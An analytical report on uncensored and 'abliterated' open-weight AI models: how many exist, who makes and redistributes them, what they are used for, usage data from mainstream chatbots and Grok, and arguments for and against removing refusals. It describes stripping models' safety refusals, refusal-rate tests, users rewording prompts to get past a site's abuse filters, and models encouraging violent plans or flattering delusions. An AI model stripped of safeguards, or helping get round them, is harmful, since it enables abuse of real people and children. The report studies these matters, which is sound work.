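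News organisations have published later figures. In May 2026 an NPR report on WYSU put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, counting models tagged with any of three terms, including "abliterated" and "uncensored". These figures don't show that the total had fallen since 10a Labs counted 12,360, because NPR's covers only one method of removing refusals and Stokel-Walker's depends on tags, which makers don't have to add. The two counts probably also used different methods, since a count of three tags should be well above a count of abliterated models alone.

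### New models and copies

Until October 2025, developers published an average of about 89 new uncensored models a month, not counting copies. In November, a free tool that automated uncensoring came into use, and over the next four and a half months the average was about 338. By 10a Labs' figures, about 44% of all original uncensored models published since January 2024 appeared in those four and a half months.

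The tool explains most of the increase but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves around 155 a month not attributed to it, compared with an earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the tool, because a fifth of all originals don't include information on how they were altered. The earlier average covers 22 months, and production may already have been above it by the autumn of 2025. However, Sokhansanj had found growth slowing by then and suggested that fewer notable new base models were coming out.

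About 640 accounts had already published uncensored models before the new tool for removing safeguards appeared, and by March 2026 there were at least 1,055. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, therefore overstated the change when he told NPR that removing a model's safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. Of all producers, 61% have published only one model, compared with just under half of those who used the new tool.

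Producers work with whatever good open-weight models are available. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since. Most of the Chinese models used are Alibaba's Qwen models. 10a Labs attributes the shift to how widely developers use Qwen, and sees no sign of a particular preference for Chinese models.

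Most uncensored models reach home users through redistribution, in which somebody else compresses the model and republishes it. Compression stores each parameter less precisely. A model with eight billion parameters at the usual 16 bits each takes up

8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes.

At 4 bits each it needs about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle, usually with some loss of quality.

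10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original. This average may be slightly too high, because some copies could be of models first published in 2023, which the count of originals leaves out. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each, while the other models averaged about two.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest made 2,905, takes requests from other users and has had about 3,000 public discussions with them. Another has compressed more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of them uncensored. The third has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Only 24% of producers also republish other people's models, and 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. Redistributors take what producers have made public, as they do with ordinary models.

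Lin and colleagues also found copies of 3,826 of the 11,598 models they studied on at least one of five smaller hosting sites. Most were on the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope, which mirror much of Hugging Face's catalogue.

### Why downloads are not users

The models in Lin and colleagues' study had an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies a total of

11,598 × 15,461 ≈ 179 million.

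Sokhansanj tracked only 43.1 million downloads. Hugging Face showed no download figures for 837 of the repositories in that study, but these cannot explain the gap. To close it, they would have needed about 163,000 downloads each, roughly 30 times the average for the others.

Most of the gap comes from which models each study included. The ten most popular models on Lin and colleagues' list account for 85 million downloads, nearly half of the total, and most of those ten are ordinary models with no refusals removed. Another 15 models had more than a million downloads each but fewer than the tenth model's 2.6 million, so together they had 15 to 38 million. The remaining 11,573 models therefore had 56 to 79 million, which is much closer to Sokhansanj's total. Some of those 15 may in fact be uncensored, in which case excluding them makes the remaining total too low.

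Repeat downloads probably widen the gap further. A developer who rents a new computer by the hour may download the same model each time, and automated tests can download it many times a day. This is more likely with a well-known base model than with an obscure uncensored one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open models in general, used Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates, because the public figures are less precise. Both studies of uncensored models relied on the public figures.

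For the same reason, downloads can overstate the number of users. They can also understate it, because a website can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. Muah.AI, the erotic role-play site, had more than 14,000 active users according to its page on Discord, a chat platform, but that figure doesn't show how many were paying customers. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose owners mentioned buying a subscription. This is a minimum, since most customers would have no reason to mention it.

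The average of 15,461 downloads per model in Lin and colleagues' study is also misleading, because fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000.

Downloads are also concentrated among a few accounts. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads and 20 received 85.8%. The article's abstract must be wrong to attribute the first figure to the top 5% of accounts, because the top 5% of the study's 1,303 accounts would be 65 accounts, including the 20 that received 85.8%. 10a Labs repeats the mistake and also applies the 60% to the number of models instead of downloads.

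Sokhansanj found that repositories labelled as compressed made up 47.5% of the total but received only 10.1% of downloads. That download share is probably too low, so it is weak evidence that few people run these models at home. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled models as uncompressed. One account received 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs lists the same account as the largest publisher of compressed copies.

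Uncensored models account for a small share of downloads, whatever the exact figure. When Sokhansanj collected the data, one ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as the 43.1 million for all 8,608 uncensored model repositories together. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and found more than three billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. The uncensored total is about 1.4% of that, although the periods don't match exactly.

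### What the models and applications are for

Lin and colleagues also recorded what makers said their models were for. The most common description was general uncensored content (5,056 models), followed by sexual role-play (3,446), other sexual content (2,411) and sexual stories (2,369). Many models appear under more than one heading. Violence, programming, hacking, medical advice, hateful speech and self-harm were much less common.

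The same study and the 10a Labs study both looked for applications that use uncensored models, including programs with code on GitHub, the main website for sharing software.

| Where | Total | For sexual role-play or stories | Category for conspiracy material | Category for academic cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face (Lin and colleagues) | 11,598 | 3,446 for role-play and 2,369 for stories, with overlap | None | None |
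| Websites (Lin and colleagues) | 52 | 37 for role-play and 8 for stories, with overlap | None | None |
| Applications on GitHub (Lin and colleagues) | 229 | 14 | None named | None named |
| Applications on GitHub (10a Labs) | 1,643 | 92 | None named | None named |

Sexual role-play dominates the websites but makes up only about 6% of the GitHub applications in both studies, partly because Lin and colleagues took some of their websites from two directories of sexual chatbots. The two groups also serve different people. More than two-thirds of the 52 websites charged customers for credits or subscriptions, whereas programmers wrote much of the code on GitHub for their own use.

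The lack of categories for conspiracy material and academic cheating is only weak evidence that unrestricted models aren't offered for them. Lin and colleagues kept 61 of the 1,167 tags that makers had put on their models, choosing those that described functions they considered malicious. As cybercrime researchers, they may not have counted a tag such as "homework". General chatbots, the largest group in 10a Labs' study at 37% of the applications, can also write a flat-Earth essay or coursework without advertising it. Still, if many people were making models specifically for either purpose, some of them would probably have said so.

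The closest thing to a conspiracy chatbot in either study is HitlerGPT, a GitHub project that trained a very small base model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, while two ordinary models refused more than 90% of them. Such a small model is unlikely to write persuasively, and Lin and colleagues tested whether it would produce hateful text, not whether the text would convince anyone.

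10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers hacking, fraud, malicious software and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, so it could include some of the sexual applications. It classed all the others as ambiguous, with no category for harmless applications such as a document summariser.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 applications and judged 14 of them, about 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or stories, and the researchers thought most of the rest had benign purposes. Some of the difference may be real, since 10a Labs' data is newer and its search included terms for particular kinds of application. But the two studies also used different criteria, and only Lin and colleagues had people classify the applications.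 The 25% describes software projects and not their users, so it doesn't measure the share of uncensored models that people use for crime.

Few of these projects have attracted much attention. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars between them, an average of seven. The 92 sexual applications averaged 3.7 stars, and the most popular had 81, about a quarter of the group's total.

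Developers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise did not follow the supply of new models, since it began in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download and run models on a home computer. Some 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, and 30% use one of Hartford's Dolphin models, which Ollama offers in its library. Developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install. AI coding assistants also made small programs much quicker to write during 2025, which may account for some of the growth.

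### Services that run the models for their customers

In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Sokhansanj concluded that such models were rarely offered online. OpenRouter's selection has changed little since. In August 2026 or later, Mastra, which makes software for AI agents, published *OpenRouter*, a list of 360 of the service's models. Only one is advertised as uncensored, and none has "abliterated" in its name.

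The list also contains about a dozen role-play models made by hobbyists and small developers. Lin and colleagues found that 18 of the 52 websites they classed as uncensored used one of these, MythoMax, more than used any other model. By their definition, OpenRouter therefore offers several uncensored models.

OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the rest of the market. The 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found were already running uncensored models before Sokhansanj's check, and the real number was probably higher. They started with 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored chat but could identify the models behind only 65, of which 52 used at least one uncensored model. If the same proportion held for all 188, the total would have been about 150, but this is a rough estimate because websites that conceal their models may differ from those that don't.

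Companies now sell access to large numbers of uncensored models. Featherless' *best uncensored ai models 2026* (2026) reports that the company's "uncensored" filter listed 781 models in July, all running on the company's own computers. Its chat plan costs $25 a month. The model count comes from a sales page and probably depends on how makers label their models, but it shows that customers no longer need a powerful computer to choose from many uncensored models.

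AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertises a service that passes requests to several suppliers of abliterated models and compares their prices. The company behind *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* markets its service to businesses, including security testers, content moderators and defence contractors, and lets them set their own rules for what the model may do.

Venice.ai is the most commercially developed service that 10a Labs found. It offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio. Many are ordinary models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with their safety training intact, but Venice also sells models it advertises as uncensored. It commissioned one of these from the creator of the Dolphin models, who altered a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Venice says the altered model refuses 2.2% of requests.

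The same Venice model is the only uncensored model on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's page *Venice* lists a price of $0.90 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a 1,000-word story of about 1,300 tokens would cost roughly a tenth of a cent. OpenRouter has also offered a free version.

Venice later had a second model made for role-play. According to its model card, *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, the model became the default for all Venice users, so customers may get an uncensored model without choosing one. There are no reliable figures on how many people use Venice.

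Venice's models have spread well beyond its own service. Redistributors published 73 copies of its first model on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub projects use either that model or Venice's API. A commercial model can therefore end up on home computers just as a hobbyist's can, with no further connection to the company that paid for it.

Companion sites don't necessarily run uncensored models. Janitor AI, where users create and chat with characters, ranks first among role-play applications in OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings*. Its users can connect it to any model on OpenRouter, including ordinary ones. The top three models in OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* are two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Hy4 flash, none of them advertised as uncensored. But OpenRouter ranks these models by total use for all purposes, so the list doesn't show which ones people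 prefer for role-play.

Some developers make uncensored models available through Telegram, a messaging app in which users can talk to automated accounts, or bots. 10a Labs found 110 projects on GitHub that mention Telegram, including bots for general chat, sexual role-play and hacking. A Telegram bot is one of the easiest ways to reach an uncensored model, because the user only has to install the app. But the projects contain code for running a bot, and one project could be behind hundreds of bots or none, so the count doesn't show how many bots are active or how many people talk to them.

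## What people ask for when they can

Counts of models and bots measure what is available, which may differ greatly from what people use. In 2025 Anthropic found that romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude. A year later, two xAI employees estimated that sexual uses accounted for well over half of Grok's traffic. Both could be right, because people take their requests to chatbots that will answer them and because the two figures measure different things.

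### Where usage figures come from

Researchers have five main sources, and each gives a different picture of who asks for what.

| Source | What it can show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations donated to researchers | The full text of real chats, which outsiders can check | Covers only people willing to let strangers read their chats |
| A company's study of its own chatbot | What a very large number of users do | The company chooses the categories and whom to leave out |
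| A routing service that passes requests to many models | How use differs between models | Covers mainly developers and enthusiasts, and nothing that runs on a home computer |
| Surveys | How many people do something, on any service | People forget, or don't admit to it |
| Leaked or exposed records | Material that users never meant to publish | Depends on what happened to be exposed |

The best-known donated collection is WildChat, about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. In 2024, the Washington Post sorted nearly 40,000 of these conversations and found that more than 7% were about sex and roughly one in six were about homework. Free, anonymous access may have attracted people who didn't want such requests attached to an account, so ordinary ChatGPT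 users may have asked about sex less often.

Exposed records can be even less typical. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* draws on about 1,200 links to images and videos made with Grok, some of them shared on a forum for deepfake pornography. The links are good evidence that Grok produced very graphic material, but not of how common it was, because links shared on such a forum will mostly lead to pornography.

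### Users, conversations, messages and tokens

A few people in long role-play sessions can account for most of a service's tokens. Suppose that 100 people each have one chatbot conversation. Ten of them role-play and send 20 messages each, while the other 90 ask a question and one follow-up. If each message and its reply total 250 tokens, the ten role-players use 50,000 tokens and the other 90 people use 45,000.

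With each new message, the app sends the model the whole conversation again. A service that counts both input and output therefore counts the early messages many times. A conversation with *n* messages from the user comes to

250 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 125 × *n* × (*n* + 1) tokens.

That is 52,500 tokens for each role-player and 750 for everyone else.

| Unit | Role-play | Everything else | Role-play's share |
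|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Conversations | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Messages from users | 200 | 180 | 53% |
| Tokens | 525,000 | 67,500 | 89% |

The gap is smaller when apps drop the oldest messages from a long conversation. A token count exaggerates role-play relative to quick questions, but it may understate role-play relative to programming, because a single coding request can include more than 20,000 tokens of existing code.

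### ChatGPT and Claude

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of a mainstream chatbot, took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Software sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, did not read any of the messages.

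Games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection another 1.9%. A much-quoted ranking had put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, but it was based on posts from Reddit, Quora and other websites, and people are probably more likely to post about an AI companion than about using AI to reword an email.

Role-play makes up only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, but that is still about 10 million messages a day. This estimate is based on the roughly 2.6 billion messages that users of the consumer versions sent each day in June 2025.

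None of the 24 categories covers sexual content. The software would probably have put an explicit story under fiction and a question about sex under health or relationships. Chatterji and colleagues also left out deleted conversations, banned accounts and users who had opted out of having their chats used for training. All three may include more sexual requests than average, so the study gives no reliable estimate of how often people ask ChatGPT for erotica.

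OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) continues the series with 53 categories instead of 24, but still leaves out banned users and anyone under 18. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, the main uses were still practical guidance, writing and looking for information. Making, analysing and finding images and other media was the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages, but OpenAI did not report what share of it was sexual. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, but the growth in personal use could be in topics such as recipes rather than romance.

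Anthropic's study, published in June 2025, found that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning that people wanted emotional support, personal advice or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The study did not count requests for Claude to write a story, so these figures would not include erotic fiction.

Anthropic suggested that sexual role-play is so rare partly because Claude's training discourages it. Claude also refused every role-play prompt in Lai's test, and users who are refused are unlikely to keep asking. The figure of less than 0.1% therefore reflects what Claude will do as well as what people want.

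### Role-play on open-weight models

OpenRouter's data is broader, because its customers can choose between hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens processed through the service. From mid-2025, when OpenRouter began to label requests consistently, role-play accounted for about 52% of open-weight models' tokens. Programming came second with 15% to 20%.

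Much of this role-play was not sexual, as far as the labels show. Across open and closed models together, nearly 60% of role-play tokens carried the label for role-playing games and 15.4% the label "Adult". If the mix was the same on open-weight models, sexual role-play came to

0.52 × 0.154 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8% of their tokens.

The true figure could be much higher. The labelling software read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and role-play apps typically begin with a description of the character. The software could therefore label a fantasy adventure as a game even if it became explicit an hour later. OpenRouter also labelled only about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People with sexual chats may have been less willing to accept.

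The 52% is also a poor measure of demand for uncensored models. Most of the open-weight models on OpenRouter have not been modified to remove refusals, and DeepSeek's was the most used family. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for role-play partly because these models have fewer content filters. Price is another likely reason, since long sessions use many tokens and role-play was among the cheaper uses per token. Closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025 and still had 42% late in the year, so many role-players evidently found a closed model permissive enough.

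Two of the five authors, including the lead author, work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Their paper calls the popularity of role-play a "substantial opportunity" for consumer apps, a conclusion that suits an investor. That is no reason to think the counts are wrong, but outsiders cannot check them against the original records.

### The claim about Grok

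The claim that sexual uses make up most of Grok's traffic comes from a single article in The Information, a technology news site, published on 25 June 2026. Other outlets repeated the claim within days. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quotes the article's key sentence, in which "two recent xAI employees estimated" that well over half of overall traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or other sexual activity.

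Some later coverage was less cautious. The subheading of Bell (2026), *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*, says that such uses "account for" well over half of traffic, without mentioning that this was an estimate. Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, kept the attribution to two former employees. None of this coverage adds a second source for the figure.

The quoted sentence does not define "traffic", which could mean requests, time, computing power or the amount of data sent. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk has pressed xAI to track "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. If the employees meant time, long role-play sessions would count heavily, as they do in a token count. If they meant computing power or data, a small number of people making videos could account for most of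 it.

The number of people involved is therefore unknown. Law (2026), in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Grok (June 2026)*, cites a company filing that reports 117 million monthly Grok users. This does not mean that more than 58 million of them use it for sex.

Other evidence makes heavy sexual use believable but does not confirm the share. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers in 2025, and 12 described seeing large volumes of explicit content while helping to train Grok, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). However, people whose job is to review a chatbot's sexual modes will see a lot of sexual content. Herald Business reports that even Grok's coding model received many requests related to pornographic or nude images, apparently because it was cheaper.

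The only measured shares cover images that Grok posted publicly on X around New Year 2026. The New York Times examined 4.4 million images from nine days and classed at least 41% as sexualised images of women, in an article included in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, counted sexualised images of anyone and estimated the share at 65%. Its report *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made 3 million such images in 11 days.

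These shares come from a craze that took off after Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. They leave out everything people did privately in the Grok app, including their conversations.

On OpenRouter, programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens that xAI's models handled in 2025. Role-play became noticeable only in late November, when some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. xAI's models can therefore appear to be used mainly for coding or mainly for pornography, depending on which customers a study covers.

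Sexual role-play dominates the uncensored websites that Lin and colleagues found, but there is weaker evidence that it dominates permissive services with many other uses. Sexual activity of all kinds may well be the largest use of Grok, but that estimate combines chats with images and videos, so role-play alone could be a minority. On OpenRouter, games made up the largest group of role-play requests.

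### Schoolwork

On ChatGPT, schoolwork is much more common than role-play. Chatterji and colleagues classed 10.2% of messages as requests for tutoring or teaching, about 25 times the share for games and role-play. At June 2025 volumes, 10.2% would be nearly 270 million messages a day. Among adults, users under 26 sent almost half of all messages, which is consistent with heavy use by students.

The figure leaves out many students. The sample excluded users who gave an age under 18, so it missed most school pupils. It also excluded universities' ChatGPT Edu accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that the continuing series understates educational use for the same reason.

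However, tutoring is not cheating, and much of the cheating may be counted in other categories. A student who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis would count under tutoring, but one who asks for a finished essay might count under writing, along with office workers who want a report.

Anthropic addressed the question more directly in April 2025, in a study of 574,740 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. In about 47% of them, the student wanted an answer or a finished piece of work with little discussion. Some of these requests looked dishonest, such as rewording a text to avoid plagiarism detection, but others could have been ordinary revision. The share that involved cheating could still be higher than 47%, because a student can also cheat by working step by step with Claude on an assignment that bans AI.

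Surveys produce much larger numbers because they count students instead of conversations. Nearly every student can use AI for assignments even if those assignments produce a small share of all messages. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,041 undergraduates for a report published in February 2025. It found that 88% had used generative AI for assessed work and 18% had put AI-written text directly into it. Some of the 18% may have had permission, and some of the other students may have done the same without admitting it.

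Schoolwork seems concentrated in mainstream assistants. Aubakirova and colleagues found that education was one of the smaller uses of open-weight models, far behind role-play and programming. This is consistent with the fact that mainstream assistants seldom refuse coursework. No comparable figures exist for models running on home computers.

### Conspiracy material

None of these studies reports a figure for conspiracy material. In OpenAI's 24 categories, a question about the Moon landings would fall under specific information and a flat-Earth essay under a general writing category. OpenRouter's categories include general knowledge, programming and translation, but not conspiracy theories. Anthropic's two studies covered students and emotional support.

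Counting such requests would be difficult even with access to the messages. A search for "vaccine" and "microchip" would return messages from believers, people checking a rumour, teachers preparing a lesson and novelists. Software would have to distinguish users who wanted an explanation from those who wanted an argument or agreement, and the difference often becomes clear only after several messages. Researchers could try this on WildChat, since its text is public, but the results would describe only people who used a free research chatbot in 2023 and 2024.

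Conspiracy material could be a tiny share of requests, as the lack of chatbots built for it might suggest, or it could be fairly common in ordinary assistants, mixed in with questions about news, health and history.

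## Whether the availability of unrestricted chatbots matters

Uncensored models are easy to find, but people can get many of the same stories, arguments and essays from an ordinary chatbot. The availability of unrestricted chatbots is a problem only if people use them to do harm that they would not have done otherwise. That argument needs four premises:

1. Mainstream assistants refuse the request.
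2. Unrestricted chatbots fulfil it.
3. People who meet a refusal switch to an unrestricted chatbot.
4. The result does harm that would not otherwise have occurred.

If one premise fails for a kind of request, the argument fails for that kind.

| | Sexual content | Conspiracy material | Academic cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do mainstream assistants refuse? | Often: 71% on average in Li and colleagues' test, but only 40% for one model | GPT-5.2 usually does; Claude, Grok and Gemini rarely do | Seldom for coursework, more often for research fraud |
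| Do unrestricted chatbots comply? | Less than their name suggests | Yes, but so do many ordinary ones | Untested |
| Do people switch after a refusal? | Anecdotes only | No evidence | No evidence |
| Is there additional harm? | Little from fiction about adults; potentially serious for real people and children | Little or none in the one comparison available | Little for coursework; possible for fabricated research |

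### How much more uncensored models will write

Lin and colleagues tested 84 models they had classed as uncensored and 22 ordinary ones on 55 harmful prompts, five on each of 11 subjects. These are the rates at which the models answered the prompts on some of those subjects.

| Subject | Uncensored models | Ordinary models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% | 59 |
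| Child abuse | 66% | 21% | 45 |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% | 34 |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% | 25 |
| All 11 subjects | 69% | 23% | 46 |

The gap for adult content was the smallest of the 11, which is surprising because many of these models are advertised by their makers for sexual role-play. The prompts came from a benchmark based on uses that AI companies prohibit, so the five prompts on adult content may have had little in common with a request for a love scene. The scoring was also crude, since software counted any reply as an answer unless it contained one of 227 stock refusal phrases. Evasive or garbled replies could therefore count as answers.

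Political campaigning is the closest of these subjects to conspiracy material, and the gap was wide there. But Costello and colleagues found that the standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the version altered to comply.

### What people do after a refusal

Direct evidence is lacking on whether people switch to unrestricted chatbots after a refusal. When a chatbot refuses to write an explicit story, the user can reword the request, try again, open a more permissive app such as Grok, read one of the many stories already online, or give up. Only some will go to the trouble of finding an uncensored model.

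Suppose that 1,000 adults ask for such a story, that ordinary chatbots refuse 71% of them, and that uncensored models comply 40% of the time. If a share *s* of the refused users switch, the number who get a story from an uncensored model is

1,000 × 0.71 × *s* × 0.40 = 284 × *s*.

That is about 14 people if 5% switch and 142 if half do. These totals are only illustrative because the two rates come from different sets of prompts, but they differ tenfold depending on the share of people who switch, which is unknown. For coursework, the refusal rate is close to zero, so the total is too, whatever share of people switch.

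The available evidence is indirect. An NPR report on WYSU mentions several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, but it doesn't say whether a mainstream chatbot had refused them first. Steel and colleagues argue that a product that refuses too much loses users to one that refuses less, so competition tends to correct excessive caution. They add that no such pressure favours safety, because the people a chatbot harms are rarely customers it loses. They give no figures on users who left. OpenAI's decision to shelve its adult mode while Grok was selling erotic companions suggests that competition pushes companies to loosen restrictions less strongly than they assume, or at least more slowly.

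Sudden changes in a company's rules would allow a better test. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers in November 2025. Researchers could compare traffic to permissive sites before and after each date, although they would still miss the use of chatbots that people run on their own computers.

### Harm that would not otherwise occur

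An explicit story about two fictional adults does little harm even if all the other premises hold. The harm from using chatbots for coursework comes mostly from ordinary ones. In the Turkish experiment, for example, pupils who had practised with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did worse in the exam. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards raised its effect on belief in conspiracy theories by an estimated 1.7 points, but the true figure could be zero.

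These are averages, however, and a few determined people could cause most of the harm. Someone who wants degrading sexual text about a former partner has more reason to keep looking for an unrestricted chatbot than someone who wants a love story. One person with one model can also write posts for hundreds of fake accounts, though an ordinary model would be enough for most conspiracy theories.

All four premises are most likely to hold for sexual material about children. Mainstream companies prohibit it without exception, and the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues tested answered about three times as many child-abuse prompts as the ordinary models did. There is also some evidence that users persist when blocked. When the role-play site Muah.AI began removing prompts that involved child sexual abuse, some users wrote new ones to get past the rules.

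Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further. This worry doesn't depend on anyone switching after a refusal. It is reasonable, but it isn't specific to altered models. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o flattered users and went along with their delusions in ChatGPT.

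### Ownership and adult choice

The best-known defence of uncensored models is still Hartford's 2023 essay. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford wrote, comparing the model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. The essay's argument is that owners decide when to use their tools and don't expect the tools to argue. In *Uncensored AI Models*, algiegray's notes quote the other half of the position, that users are responsible for what they do with the output.

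The ownership argument is strong for an adult who reads erotica alone. It is weaker where somebody else is involved. Owning a computer doesn't justify everything people do with uncensored models, just as owning a camera doesn't entitle anyone to photograph a neighbour undressed. Unlike a toaster, a chatbot can also encourage its owner. Hartford also published models for strangers to download, and companies now rent access to others, which raises the same questions as supplying any product.

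Hartford's more technical argument is "composability". Developers who want to give a model their own values need a starting point that follows instructions but has no values built in, or they will have to work against someone else's. At least one company now sells something like this, an unrestricted model to which business customers add their own rules. The argument justifies supplying such a model to developers, but it has little bearing on whether the public should get one without any rules added.

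In a follow-up reposted on Bored Reading, Hartford had GPT-4 write a rebuttal, expecting it to be more civil than human opponents. Hartford saw merit on both sides but judged the original argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

### Privacy

A model on a home computer works without the internet and sends no record of the conversation to a company. This privacy matters especially for sexual requests. In 2024 hackers stole users' prompts from the chatbot site Muah.AI, which gave anyone who had typed a private fantasy there reason to worry. The stolen data also included prompts describing child sexual abuse, which would not have come to light if users had typed them into a model on a home computer.

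Privacy is an argument for open-weight models in general. An unaltered Llama or Qwen model is just as private as an uncensored one when it runs on the same laptop. The user needs an uncensored version only if the original refuses, so the case for removing refusals requires a reason other than privacy. Someone who chats on an uncensored website doesn't get the privacy of a locally run model, whatever the site promises.

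### Refusals that get in the way of legitimate work

Complaints about over-refusal cover two problems. Sometimes a model refuses a harmless request by mistake, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently did when asked to help plan a romantic date. Other times it correctly applies a rule that the user thinks is wrong, such as OpenAI's restriction on explicit fiction. Better training can fix the mistakes, but users would still object to the rule.

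It now seems fairly rare for a leading model to mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. The six models in the Future of Life Institute's list all did well on XSTest, which checks for this mistake. Products can still block harmless messages, as Meta AI's filter often did with opening messages.

Professionals have a stronger complaint. Of the models Lin and colleagues collected, 1,390 were built for programming, medicine and anatomy, or offensive cybersecurity, where ordinary models often refuse requests because the knowledge is sensitive. Security testers need to write attack code to test whether their own systems can withstand it. Meguimtsop and colleagues found a similar conflict between strictness and helpfulness in research ethics, so keeping other people safe will probably always mean refusing some honest users.

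A doctor who needs frank answers about drug doses doesn't need a model that will also write propaganda. Companies could relax the rules for verified professionals, and developers could fine-tune a model for one field and leave its other refusals alone. But verification excludes amateurs and people who want to stay anonymous, and Cao and colleagues showed that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals in general.

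### Research

Researchers also need models that don't refuse requests. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR that unrestricted models help catch criminals and study cybersecurity, and Hunter said that police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had altered, to test how persuasive a model without safeguards would be.

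That experiment didn't require anyone to publish the altered model. A specialist organisation made it, and the researchers used it under controlled conditions. The same arrangement would work for many projects, but less well for a graduate student with no contacts at such an organisation, or for anyone studying the uncensored models that the public uses.

### A few companies setting the limits

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free tool that automated uncensoring in late 2025, objects that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in". Weidmann argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

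Chinese models are the best example in Weidmann's favour. The model with the second-most likes on Lin and colleagues' list is r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity modified to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Few people outside China would call that change a loss of safety. An American company's rule against erotica is much milder, but critics can fairly say that the company is also unelected.

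Users are less dependent on any one company than this suggests, because companies set different rules. Meta and xAI allow erotica between adults, while Anthropic bans it, and several mainstream models will argue for a conspiracy theory. Weidmann's larger point about power is also weaker than it seems, because removing refusals from an open-weight model does not give the public access to the more capable systems that the leading laboratories keep to themselves.

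### What a host can remove

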